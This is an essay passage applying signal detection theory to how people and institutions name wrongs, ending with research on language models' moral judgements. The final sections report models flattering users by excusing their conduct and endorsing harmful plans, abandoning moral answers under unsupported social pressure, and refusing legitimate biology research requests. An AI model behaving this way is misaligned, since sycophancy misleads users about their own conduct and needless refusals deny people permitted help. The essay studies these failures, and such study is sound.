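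At first the office has one category, harassment, and asks only how harsh the treatment was. If it upholds only complaints of very harsh treatment, it catches the humiliation but misses all the cases like Harps's, and it wrongly condemns the supervisors who shout. If it lowers the standard enough to catch those cases, it upholds every complaint. Now suppose it splits the category in two. For one, it asks whether the supervisor repeatedly humiliated this employee in particular, and for the other, whether the trouble started after she turned him down. The office upholds a complaint if either answer is yes, and it answers each question correctly nine times in ten.

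| Method | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One question, high standard | 20 | 30 |
| One question, low standard | 0 | 60 |
| Two questions | About 4 | About 11 |

The two questions greatly reduce both errors compared with the high standard. The improvement comes from the questions, not the names, since the office could ask both under the single heading of harassment. But an official with only one concept may not think of the second question. A separate name for pressure of this kind would have given Cornell's director of personnel a reason to ask about more than touching.

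Each added category gives the office another chance to condemn someone by mistake, so a new one is worth adding only if it catches enough wrongs that the others miss. If the office asked ten questions of this sort, each with the same rate of error, it would miss only one or two real cases but uphold about 39 of the 60 complaints that were not harassment.

### When a finer concept does harm

Dular's example, "nonconsensual sex", is itself a finer concept, and the distinction it draws creates the error. It sets some rapes apart, apparently those in which the victim did not explicitly refuse, and classifies them as less serious. A victim who was unconscious could not refuse, but the act is no less wrong.

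The same danger explains why widening an old word is sometimes better than coining a new one. When reformers wanted the law to recognise that a husband can rape his wife, a separate, milder-sounding name would have suggested that this was a different and lesser wrong. Morgan defends the widening of "marriage" for the related reason that same-sex couples wanted the recognition that comes with the existing word, which another name would not have given them. The change deprived some people of a convenient word for a union they valued because it was exclusively heterosexual, but Morgan thinks this was a good thing. He objects to taking a word away from people who need it for legitimate purposes.

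Whether to coin a new word or widen an old one depends partly on whether the new cases deserve the same response as the old ones. A supervisor who humiliates people and one who punishes a woman for ending a relationship may both deserve dismissal, but an investigator needs different evidence for each. That is a good reason to distinguish them in an investigation, but it doesn't make either less serious.

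New terms can also go wrong in the same way as old ones. "Emotional labour" was precise when Hochschild coined it, but its meaning widened within a few decades. "Disinformation" was meant to help people distinguish lies from honest mistakes, but someone who applies it to both makes them harder to tell apart. New words are hard to spread, too. Gibbons cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who notes that old words often have a prestige that new ones lack. Gibbons replies that old political words often have a bad reputation instead.

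### Examples and measurements

Most changes of meaning do no harm of this kind. "Meat" once meant food in general, but nobody lost the ability to talk about food when it came to mean animal flesh. "Mouse" now also means a computer device, and people can still use it for the animal. In the University of Leeds' *Language change harms ability to communicate and understand*, Morgan calls language change "overwhelmingly not harmful". Evidence that a word has widened therefore doesn't by itself show that people have lost the means to say something. We would also need to know that no other term expresses the old meaning as well, and that people now understand or communicate less than they did.

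The evidence for this last point consists mostly of examples. Alice, Bella and Charlie are imaginary. Falbo and Dular discuss real events, which show that the mechanisms are plausible, but a few chosen cases cannot show how common the mechanisms are. Gibbons treats the risk that a change will backfire as an empirical question and calls for case studies of both successes and failures. Morgan repeats Haslam's concern that using "depression" for ordinary sadness may trivialise the clinical disorder, but this example looks weaker beside the available data, because Xiao and colleagues found that the words used near "depression" had become more severe.

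*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring the effect. In five studies covering workplace bullying, trauma and sexual harassment, 1,819 American participants learned about marginal examples of a harm, severe ones or a mixture. Broadening the concept made the harm seem less serious, which supports the idea that mild cases can change how people think about a whole category. But the people who saw mild examples were not necessarily mistaken, because a category that includes milder cases is less serious on average. They would be making an error only if they then underestimated a severe case.

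An experiment could test for that error directly. Researchers could show one group many stories in which "gaslighting" means an ordinary lie, and another group stories that use the word in its narrower sense. Both groups would then read new accounts of relationships, some of them abusive, and decide what was happening in each and how serious it was. They would need to do more than judge whether each account was "gaslighting", because people with the wider concept would still apply the word to the abusive cases. If over-naming only lowers a threshold, the first group should wrongly report more abuse but miss less of it. If the two errors feed each other, the first group should wrongly report more abuse and also miss more of it.

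## Who makes each error and who pays for it

Some people see sexism or racism in incidents where others see nothing. Their admirers say they notice wrongs that the rest of us miss, which in signal detection terms means they have higher sensitivity. Their critics say they are too quick to accuse, which means they have a lower threshold. Both could be right about the same person. Anyone choosing whose judgements a system should learn values from needs to know how far each is right, and who will suffer when those judgements are mistaken.

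### Seeing more or saying it sooner

The psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Janet Swim applied signal detection theory to this disagreement in a 1998 book chapter. They treated discrimination as the signal and everything else that goes on between people as noise. For example, a woman whose manager interrupts her has to judge whether he does it because she is a woman or does it to everybody. If she has often experienced discrimination, she may have learned to tell the two apart, which would raise her sensitivity. She may also have learned that discrimination is common, which would lower her threshold.

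Merritt (2026) reports in *A missed opportunity* that almost 300 works have cited the chapter, but hardly any measured sensitivity and threshold separately. She describes a study that showed people five scenes, four of which contained subtle slights against a group. Someone who called every scene biased would have looked like an excellent detector. Separating sensitivity from threshold requires many biased and unbiased cases, each with a correct answer fixed in advance.

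*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments of this kind, with 1,704 participants, all white native English speakers and about half of them women. Participants first learned how a company decided on pay raises. Employees deserved a raise if their three performance scores averaged above 3.5, but participants weren't told this rule and had to learn it by predicting decisions until they got 18 out of 20 right. They then heard that employees had complained of bias, and reviewed 256 decisions, most of them close calls, each shown with a face, a name and the three scores. They flagged any decision that seemed biased enough to need a closer look. In the first study, the company's panel refused raises to half the women who deserved them and gave raises to half the men who didn't.

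The third study, with 487 participants, separates most clearly because the panel made the same mistakes about men as about women. Average sensitivity was 1.74, and the average threshold was a little stricter than midway. In the bell-curve model, a participant with these averages catches about 76% of the unjust decisions and flags about 15% of the fair ones. The table shows, in standard deviations, what changed these averages.

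| What differed | Threshold | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The panel refused a raise instead of granting one | Lower by 0.41 | Higher by 0.07 |
| The decision fitted a familiar pattern of sexism (a woman refused or a man granted a raise) | Lower by 0.04 | No clear difference |
| The participant was a woman | Lower by 0.08 | Lower by 0.14 |

Greater harm made people slightly better at detecting discrimination, as Barrett and Swim had suggested, but it mostly made them more willing to call a decision biased, whether or not it was. Generosity may explain some of this. In the fifth study, participants decided on the raises themselves and tended to grant doubtful ones, so a panel that refused a raise would more often have contradicted their own decision.

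The familiar pattern had a larger effect in the first study, where the panel favoured men. When the second study reversed the panel's bias, the effect nearly disappeared but did not reverse. Participants had evidently learned from the panel's record without giving up their initial expectations.

In the third study, women were slightly more willing than men to call a decision biased but no better at detecting bias. Judging from the figures, both flagged about 76% of the unjust decisions, while women flagged about 17% of the fair ones and men about 13%. Jakob and colleagues are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this. Men also did slightly better at checking whether employees had gone to the right one of two equally good departments, a task that had little to do with discrimination. In the first study, 39.5% of women and 23.8% of men dropped out before the end, so those who remained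 may have differed in ways unrelated to gender.

The design also leaves out most of what experience might teach. Everyone had learned the same rule, and applying it required only averaging three scores. Carmita Wood's supporters and the benefits official disagreed about which acts counted as wrong, but the experimenters had settled that question before anyone took part. The study shows that readiness to say "biased" can vary without any gain in accuracy, but it leaves open whether people with long experience of discrimination see more than others in ordinary life.

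People also lean different ways in different settings. Participants in this study leaned slightly towards "unbiased", perhaps because most of the decisions they saw were fair. But in the nine experiments in *Promiscuous condemnation*, Hester, Payne and Gray found that people generally tend to assume ambiguous actions are immoral.

### Child welfare in California

Institutions have thresholds too. Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, treated the American child welfare system as a single judge. Referring a child to the authorities counts as a judgment that a wrong has occurred. The referral is a hit if investigators substantiate the allegation and a false alarm if they do not. A miss is a maltreated child whom nobody refers.

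The referrals are from California in 2010. To estimate the misses, Mumpower and McClelland took the rate of maltreatment in each racial group from a national survey of 2005–06 and subtracted the substantiated cases. The survey's Harm Standard counted only children who had already suffered demonstrable harm, while its Endangerment Standard also counted those whom abuse or neglect had put in danger. The figures below are per 1,000 children in each group.

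| Standard | Group | Maltreated | Misses | Miss rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangerment | Black | 49.6 | 27.0 | 54% | 94.1 | 10% |
| Endangerment | Hispanic | 30.2 | 20.6 | 68% | 38.0 | 4% |
| Endangerment | White | 28.6 | 21.2 | 74% | 32.2 | 3% |
| Harm | Black | 24.0 | 1.4 | 6% | 94.1 | 10% |
| Harm | Hispanic | 14.2 | 4.6 | 32% | 38.0 | 4% |
| Harm | White | 12.6 | 5.2 | 41% | 32.2 | 3% |

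Under the Endangerment Standard, Black children bore more of both errors than white children did. The system's sensitivity was almost the same for both groups (1.18 and 1.19), but its threshold was lower for Black children. It therefore missed a smaller share of maltreated Black children (54%, compared with 74% of maltreated white children) and wrongly referred about three times as large a share of those who had not been maltreated. Black children still had more misses relative to their population, about 27 per 1,000 children compared with 21, because the survey had found more maltreatment among them (49.6 per 1,000 compared with 28.6).

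A single threshold would still have left the burdens unequal. If the system had applied its threshold for white children to Black children, false alarms among Black children would have fallen from 94 to 32 per 1,000, about the same as for white children. But misses would have risen from 27 to about 37, compared with 21 for white children.

Under the Harm Standard, the system missed fewer Black children than white ones, both as a share and per 1,000. Whether Black children bore more of both errors therefore depends on whether the concept of maltreatment is broad enough to include children who are in danger but not yet harmed.

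Mumpower and McClelland do not conclude that the system was racist. Once researchers allow for poverty and other risks, race adds little or nothing to predictions of maltreatment, and the different thresholds might reflect similar factors. The reference standard is also weak, because investigators' findings are an imperfect guide to whether a child was maltreated and national rates may not fit California. The survey drew on official investigations and on professionals such as police officers and teachers, so it would have left out any maltreatment that none of them recognised. If they all lacked the concept needed to recognise some kind of maltreatment, misses of that kind would appear in the table as correct rejections.

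A group can also bear more of both errors because judges see its members less clearly. In a computer simulation run by Hoffman and others, participants played police officers who had to shoot armed criminals but spare citizens holding harmless objects. Participants wrongly shot at Black people more often than white people, partly because they were worse at telling guns from harmless objects when a Black person held them.

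### Who bears what

Counting errors by group leaves out many of the people the errors affect. A mistaken verdict can harm someone who was neither accuser nor accused, and an accusation may leave the person it was meant to help worse off.

| Person | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised victim | Self-blame, and no remedy | None directly |
| Falsely accused person | None | Loss of reputation, work or liberty |
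| Person wrongly told she is a victim | None | Needless distress, or the loss of a good relationship |
| Later victims | The wrongdoer carries on | Listeners are slower to believe them |
| Bystanders | A danger they do not know about | Fear of blame for harmless conduct |

Most arguments about the two errors compare the unrecognised victim with the falsely accused person. The person wrongly told that she is a victim gets less attention, although she can lose a lot. If a woman's friends convince her that an ordinary lie was gaslighting, she may leave a partner she would otherwise have forgiven. She is also unlikely to complain, because she believes them. Victims of under-naming often stay silent too, because they lack a concept for what happened to them.

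Major, Quinton and McCoy (2002) argue in *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination* that blaming a setback on prejudice can protect a person's self-esteem when the evidence for prejudice is clear. A woman who sees that an interviewer rejected her out of sexism need not conclude that she is bad at her job. A victim whose mistreatment goes unrecognised loses that protection. But they also argue that people who see themselves as victims of constant, pervasive prejudice typically have lower self-esteem and well-being. This is an association, and some of those people may be unhappy because they do face a great deal of prejudice.

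No experiment here tests what happens to people who wrongly come to believe that someone has wronged them. The nearest analogy comes from psychiatry, in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024). Participants read descriptions of people whose symptoms were so mild that earlier readers were evenly split on whether a disorder was present. Half the participants also read a sentence giving a diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder. The first study had 261 participants, and the second, which used different disorders, had 684.

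In both studies, the label made participants more likely to think that the person needed professional treatment, though the effect was small (4.05 against 3.91 on a five-point scale in the second study). Other effects were less consistent:

- Empathy rose in the first study but not in the second.
- Support for allowances such as extra time at work rose clearly only in the second.
- In the first study, participants thought a labelled person's problems were more likely to last.
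- In the second, they thought a labelled person had less control over them.

By analogy, telling a woman that she is a victim of gaslighting might bring her sympathy and offers of help, but also lead others to think she can do less about her situation. However, the participants were onlookers, and the study did not measure how labelled people saw themselves. Altmann and colleagues cite separate research in which college students who called themselves depressed felt less control over their symptoms than others with equally severe symptoms, but this does not show that the label caused the feeling. The analogy is also limited because distress is not a wrong and a borderline diagnosis is not necessarily false.

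Either error can harm later victims. The professor who harassed Wood was free to harass her successor, and Gibbons argues that when listeners think an accusation is exaggerated, they can come to doubt the next speaker. Someone who wants to protect future victims therefore cannot assume that the lowest threshold for naming a wrong will protect them.

### One learner and millions of people

Human officials make different mistakes from one another. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of missing a particular kind of wrong, independently of the others. If a victim can take her case to three of them, the chance that all three will miss the wrong is less than 1%. But if all three rely on the same program, and it misses that kind of wrong, they will all miss it.

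A shared program may make no more errors on average than independent officials. If officials judge a million cases once each and have a one-in-five chance of missing the wrong in each case, they would miss about 200,000. If there is a one-in-five chance that a shared program misses this kind of wrong completely, and it otherwise catches every case, the expected number of misses is also 200,000, but the actual number will be either none or a million. False alarms can be repeated in the same way. If a program mistakes a community's slang for abuse, people who use that slang will face the same accusation wherever the program operates.

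Every row of the table changes when many people rely on the same program. The unrecognised victim and the falsely accused person both lose the chance of a second opinion. A woman wrongly told that she is a victim may ask her friends, who consult the same program and agree, so one verdict looks like several. Many more people may be wronged before anyone notices a miss, because no judge is reaching a different verdict. Bystanders may begin to avoid whatever the program labels as wrong. Needless questions also add up. If a question takes ten seconds to answer, asking it of a million innocent people a day uses nearly 2,800 hours of their time.

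One advantage of a shared error is that correcting the program corrects every future case at once. Making the same correction among thousands of officials could take years.

Repetition may also affect how people judge the wrongs themselves. Somers (2023) reports in *Repeatedly seeing headlines of wrongdoing reduces perception of moral offense* that people who see the same headline about corporate misconduct several times are more likely to believe it but consider the misconduct less unethical. Pillai and others tested this by texting headlines to 607 Americans during their daily lives, then asking for their ratings after 15 days. If the effect extends to a chatbot that repeats an accusation, its users might come to believe the accusation but care less about that kind of wrong. The experiment used news headlines, so it supports this only indirectly.

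### Why condemnation is hard to take back

Correcting over-naming often means telling people that something is less bad than they thought, which many are reluctant to do. *Reluctance to Downplay*, by Geiser, Silver and Small, reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. People who judged a lesser wrong first readily condemned a worse one more strongly. People who judged the worse wrong first distinguished less between the two, and often condemned the lesser one just as strongly.

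In an early experiment in the project, presented in the poster *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2022) asked 1,168 people how severely to punish sexual misconduct by the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who judged Louis CK first gave him 4.9 on average and Weinstein 7.8, while those who judged Weinstein first gave Weinstein 7.6 and Louis CK 5.5. In the first group, 6% gave both men the same punishment, compared with 17% in the second.

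People seem to fear that calling one offence less bad than another will look like excusing it. They were more reluctant to do so when the judgement reflected on their own character, and observers' opinions of their character followed a similar pattern. According to USC Marshall's *New Study Explores People's Reluctance to Downplay Moral Transgressions*, this reluctance may also help explain how outrage grows in groups, because members have a reason to match or exceed each other's anger. This behaviour resembles the grandstanding that Tosi and Warmke describe, except that here people may only want to avoid looking callous.

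*Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, 2025) found a related difference between praise and blame. In four experiments with 1,617 participants, how much responsibility people assigned for an act depended more on its size when the act was good than when it was bad.

All these experiments compared one wrong with a greater or smaller one, so they bear most directly on inflation. Participants were never asked to withdraw an accusation against someone who had done nothing wrong. Saying "this is not wrong at all" would probably look even more like downplaying, but clear proof of innocence might make it easier to say. The results also do not show which punishments were correct. People who judged Louis CK first may have been too lenient, or those who judged him second too harsh.

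The order of cases could still matter to developers who train programs on human ratings. A labeller who reads a rude joke after a threat of violence may rate the joke more harshly than if she had read it alone. Varying the order would at least stop the same messages from always following the worst ones.

### Unequal burdens and unequal weights

The threshold formula already gives more weight to a miss that does more harm. An employee who would lose her right to live in the country if she resigned suffers more from an ignored complaint than a colleague who could easily find another job. That is a reason to act on weaker evidence in her case, at least when acting means moving her to another team. The extra weight depends on her situation, so anyone in the same situation should get it, whatever group they belong to.

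Giving extra weight to a whole group is harder to justify, since the same group may bear the additional false alarms. In child welfare, a wrongly suspected family will usually belong to the same racial group as the child investigators want to protect. Mumpower and McClelland calculate that, under the Harm Standard, the system behaved as if missing one maltreated Black child was as bad as wrongly referring about 60 others, compared with about 14 for white children. They find it hard to think of a reason for the difference. A Black parent facing a baseless investigation could reasonably see it as extra suspicion, even if others might see it as extra protection for Black children.

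In sexual harassment cases, the accuser is often a woman and the accused a man, so a lower threshold for women's complaints would shift some of the burden of error from women to men. Defenders of the change can say that men have long benefited from misses, but a man who is falsely accused may never have benefited from one, and punishing him does not compensate the women who suffered. This objection is strong when the complaint gets the man fired, but much weaker when it only gets the woman help.

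The people who set the weights are often harmed by neither error. The New York benefits official lost nothing by turning Wood away. Black families in California had more reason than most to take both errors seriously, since their children were at greater risk of a baseless referral and, under the Endangerment Standard, of going unnoticed. They might well have disagreed about the right balance, but they would have known the harm each error could do. They could also have asked for a more accurate system. With a sensitivity of 2 instead of 1.18 for Black children, it could have cut the misses from 27 to about 12 per 1,000 without wrongly referring any more children.

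## Which errors language models make

Language models make both errors, excusing conduct that people condemn and flagging or refusing things that are harmless. It is much harder to say which error they make more often, because the result depends on which verdicts researchers treat as correct and which answers they let a model give.

### How training can produce each error

A model can miss a wrong because its training text hardly mentions it. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares how widely people use each of the world's 7,613 living languages with how much of it appears online. It classes 27% of languages as strong in daily life but almost absent from the internet. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little online text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and far more online text than expected for a language that size. If Javanese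 has a word for a kind of mistreatment that English has no word for, a model trained on web pages may never learn it. Because Khanna and Li measured text rather than moral verdicts, their results show where gaps are likely but not how many wrongs models miss.

Models may also create gaps of their own. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a model erases or misrepresents people's experience because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret it. The paper's main example is a set of Midjourney images of imagined group selfies from the past. Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors grin at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztec warriors with no sign of the violent conquest.

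Kay and colleagues think developers' safety checks and human raters tend to overlook such mistakes, because the mistakes reflect misunderstandings common in the wider culture. They also cite a test in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, gave lower average death tolls for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. The paper gives examples of missed wrongs but no error rates for them.

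Instructions to labellers can introduce either error. If developers tell labellers that harassment requires touching, as Cornell's personnel director seems to have assumed, the model will learn to miss cases like Kate Harps's. If developers instead tell them to mark anything that might upset someone, the model will learn to flag ordinary disagreement.

Developers often have several people label each example and then merge their answers. Suppose three people label accounts of relationships, and each independently has a 20% chance of recognising a real case of coercive control and a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless quarrel for one.

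| Rule for merging labels | Real cases labelled as control | Harmless quarrels labelled as control |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three must agree | 10% | 3% |
| One is enough | 49% | 27% |

A model trained on labels merged by majority rule would learn that most coercive control is innocent, even though some labellers recognised it. The looser rule would correctly label many more real cases, but it would also add many false alarms to the training data.

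Developers may also penalise only one kind of mistake. If a model loses marks for every harmful answer and none for a needless refusal, it scores best by refusing whenever there is any doubt. Training on users' ratings may have the opposite effect and teach a model to excuse its users. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people trust models more, and rate them more highly, when the models side with them.

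### One model and two reference standards

Two papers by Skórski and Landowska show that how much moral content language models appear to miss depends heavily on the reference standard. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (July 2025), they concluded that models systematically under-detect moral content, but in *Beyond Human Judgment* (August 2025), they concluded that models miss far less of it than people do.

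Both papers asked models whether a text expressed any of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each value includes its opposite, so a complaint about cruelty counts as care. The August paper tested three models on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, with some 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for the human annotators. The models raised false alarms on 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1% for the annotators. In the bell-curve model, these averages imply a sensitivity of about 1.85 for the models and 1.21 for the annotators. By this standard, the models were more likely to report moral content and also better at distinguishing it from other content.

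Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, on the same collection of Reddit comments.

| Kind of moral value | Misses, July | Misses, August | False alarms, July | False alarms, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 27.2% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.5% |

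The main difference is how the researchers merged the annotators' verdicts. In July they counted a comment as expressing loyalty if any annotator had marked it that way. In August they used a statistical method that estimates each annotator's reliability and weights their verdicts accordingly. Different instructions to the model could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. In the July paper, a more elaborate prompt reduced misses of loyalty only from 53.5% to 44.6% and raised false alarms from 10.0% to 18.3%.

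The rule can reverse a comparison between a model and people. Suppose, for example, that three annotators read 100 comments. All three mark 10 comments as moral, two mark another 10, one marks another 20, and nobody marks the remaining 60. A model flags all 10 comments with three marks, 8 of those with two, 4 of those with one and 3 of those with none.

| A comment counts as moral if | Model's misses | Average annotator's misses | Model's false alarms | Average annotator's false alarms |
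|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any annotator marked it | 45% | 42% | 5% | 0% |
| At least two marked it | 10% | 17% | 9% | 8% |

The model misses more moral comments than the average annotator under the first rule and fewer under the second, even though the answers being scored are the same. The first rule treats a comment as moral if any annotator marks it, so an annotator can never raise a false alarm. If she marks a comment by mistake and the model doesn't, the model is scored as having missed it.

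The August method avoids that problem, but the researchers counted each model as one more annotator when they estimated which texts had moral content, so a model's answers helped set the standard for marking them. The news passages had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so a model's answer could have carried a lot of weight there. The researchers also asked an independent expert to review posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators. The expert mostly agreed with the models, which is good evidence that the annotators missed some moral content. But because the review covered only those posts, it could not reveal moral content that the models had also missed.

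A reference standard can contain many misses even when its makers are careful. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected German passages in which someone uses a moral value to support a demand. Two trained annotators judged each passage, and an expert settled their disagreements. Three experts then reread the test-set passages that had been classed as neutral and found 278 more that qualified. If the researchers had stopped after the first round, a model that correctly identified those 278 would have had them all counted as false alarms. The researchers also found their passages by searching for about 3,000 morality-related words, so the collection leaves out moral appeals that use none of those words.

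The July paper compared language models with a smaller program trained on the annotators' labels, and the smaller program did better. On the Reddit comments, its error rates imply an average sensitivity of about 1.6, against 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers trained the program on the tweets instead, its sensitivity on the Reddit comments fell to about 1.1. Much of its advantage therefore seems to have come from learning how one group of annotators labelled one collection.

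Both papers test whether a model can detect moral language, not whether it can detect wrongs. One of their examples of moral content is a post telling people to respect their elders and follow traditional values, which describes no wrong. Carmita Wood told the benefits office that she left her job for "personal" reasons. A model that found no moral language in her answer would be correct by either paper's standards, but it would miss the harassment that made her leave. Low miss rates on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can detect wrongs that people describe in neutral words or have no words for.

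### The effect of the answer options

The answers that researchers allow can matter as much as the labels. In *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, Zhou (2026) studied a Chinese style of irony called *yinyang*, in which a writer mocks an opinion by pretending to agree with it. In one experiment, three Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified 80 neutral texts written in this style. When the models could choose only among toxicity, group discrimination and suspected misinformation, they misread the texts 83.6% of the time. Adding a "benign" option reduced this to 60.2%.

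The first figure partly reflects a badly designed question, since none of the options was correct. The second is better evidence of over-naming, because the models could have chosen the right answer and usually did not. But the texts were few and deliberately difficult, so neither figure shows how often these models misread ordinary messages.

Irony also led models to miss wrongs. Zhou wrote 300 statements in both a formal and an ironic style, and the average error rate of five models rose from 10.9% on the formal versions to 23.5% on the ironic ones. In most of the mistakes, the model chose a label that was not serious enough. An instruction to judge what the writer meant cut errors on the ironic versions from 28.8% to 19.2% in the four models that received it. False alarms on the neutral texts rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. If that result holds up, the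 instruction made the models better at telling wrongs from neutral texts, not just more willing to label a text as wrong.

People also find ironic statements hard to judge. Three outside annotators judged a sample of the statements, and their majority verdict matched the research team's labels on only 52.9% of the 34 ironic ones. The models' error rate on that sample was 28.3% when scored against the team's labels and 52.4% when scored against the annotators' majority verdict.

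The wording of a yes-or-no question can affect which error a model appears to make. Earlier research found that a model too often gives the same answer when asked whether it approves of an action and, separately, whether it opposes it. If the model answers "no" to both, a researcher who asked only whether it approves could read the answer as condemnation and report that the model over-names wrongs. A researcher who asked only whether it opposes the action could read the same answer as permission and report that the model under-names them.

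Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the cause of yes-no bias by putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models about 1.35 million times. He varied whether the question asked about approval or opposition and which option came first, and he sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. He scored the bias from −1 to 1, where −1 means a model answers "no" however he puts the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extra reasoning, scored −0.91. Its tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its tendency to choose the last option accounted for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed.

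Some newer models had the opposite problem and looked less biased than they were. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, scored only −0.08 on the ordinary yes-or-no test, but with neutral labels it showed a preference of 0.42 for affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. These results show that a one-word answer is a poor measure of whether a model is too ready to condemn or too ready to permit, and they do not show that models in general have either tendency.

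Huang found that letting models state their decisions in their own words removed most of the difficulty. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of their replies, and two other models that classified the replies agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. His dilemmas have no agreed answers, so he measured the models' consistency rather than their accuracy.

### Excusing the user

The clearest evidence of under-naming comes from cases where people ask a model about their own behaviour. Researchers call a model socially sycophantic when it affirms its users too readily. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), earlier research found that models affirmed users' actions 49–51% more often than humans did.

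Many of these studies use a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treated the top-rated reply's verdict as correct. Where the verdict was that the poster was at fault, the models they tested said the poster was not at fault 75.0% of the time. These were small open models, and the most advanced ones may do better.

The top-rated reply is a questionable standard because one forum's users may have unusual views about how to treat a sister or a flatmate. In another test, which depends less on that standard, the researchers gave the models two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side. The models cleared both narrators 62.9% of the time. In each of those cases, if either narrator was at fault, the models missed at least one wrong.

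To reduce such misses, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model list the other people a user's conduct would affect and predict whether each would find a given reply unacceptable. They then trained it to prefer replies that nobody would reject. The rate at which it cleared people whom Reddit blamed fell from 75.0% to 34.1%, and the rate at which it cleared both sides of a conflict fell from 62.9% to 26.6%. Its rate of endorsing users' stated plans to do something harmful fell from 34.4% to 3.4%.

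The training also made the main model they tested more likely to blame people whom Reddit had cleared. Its overall score still improved, but that score combines both errors, so it does not show how much of the change came from better sensitivity and how much from a lower threshold. More training was not always better, because the model endorsed fewer of its users' actions with each further round. The researchers chose their settings so that it would stop near the human rate.

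They also trained a model to take no side. When users announced harmful plans, 96% of its replies were neutral, but it was more likely than the model trained on other people's reactions to accept a user's account of the situation and reassure the user. When one user said he had cheated on his girlfriend, the neutral model replied that his feelings were valid and said nothing about what he had done to her, so it still failed to name the wrong.

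Some measures of sycophancy may count good manners as agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to be more receptive to the other person's point of view without changing their conclusions. The rewritten replies scored as more sycophantic on common measures, such as whether a reply validates the user or softens its criticism. This casts doubt on studies that judge models by their tone, but much less on the 75.0% figure, which depends on whether the model said the person was at fault.

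### Social pressure in both directions

People who argue with a model can change its moral verdicts. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions, each with two possible answers. They then asked again, adding without any support that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. The table shows how often models changed their answers under strong pressure.

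| Type of question | Changed a wrong answer when pushed towards the correct one | Changed a correct answer when pushed towards the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, the models accepted good corrections somewhat more often than bad ones, but on moral questions they accepted both about equally often. Asking them to reason before answering raised both acceptance rates on moral questions to about 51%, and telling them to ignore other people's opinions lowered both to about 17%. Neither instruction helped the models distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

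Kim and Flanigan show that the models they tested often changed a moral answer when nobody had given them a reason to. They also conclude that the models cannot tell which way moral pressure is pushing them, but their data don't establish this. Before any pressure, the models chose the correct moral answer only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. If their first answers were unrelated to the correct ones, we would expect pressure to work equally well whether it pushed them toward the correct answer or away from it. The low scores might reflect poor moral judgement, labels that many people would dispute, or the way the researchers turned the material into two-option questions. The models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, were also fairly old by 2026.

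### Refusals and moralising

Needless refusals are the most common measure of excessive caution in models, although refusing a harmless request is not quite the same as calling it wrong, because refusing and naming should have separate thresholds. Older tests use harmless requests that sound alarming, such as asking how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on thousands of requests from public tests and found that they scored close to the maximum on the classic tests of over-refusal, which suggests that current models rarely refuse harmless requests because of alarming wording.

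Language models do much worse in some specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on requests about biological research. On average, they refused 20.0% of the requests that the researchers had written to be legitimate, and gave only partial help with many others. Over the whole test, which also included borderline and potentially dangerous requests, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three of the models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Any general claim that language models are too cautious, or not cautious enough, will therefore be false of some of them.

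In the study, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which suggests poor sensitivity. If it could distinguish the two but were too cautious, it would have refused the borderline requests more often. Changing its refusal threshold would change both rates but would not correct their order.

Excessive caution can also prevent a program from examining real wrongs. In additional experiments for their August paper, Skorski and Landowska found that a content filter on Microsoft's Azure service rejected about 10% of the tweets as abusive or sexual. One of them was a racist attack on protesters. The filter blocked that tweet, so a researcher could not have used the model to identify what was wrong with it.

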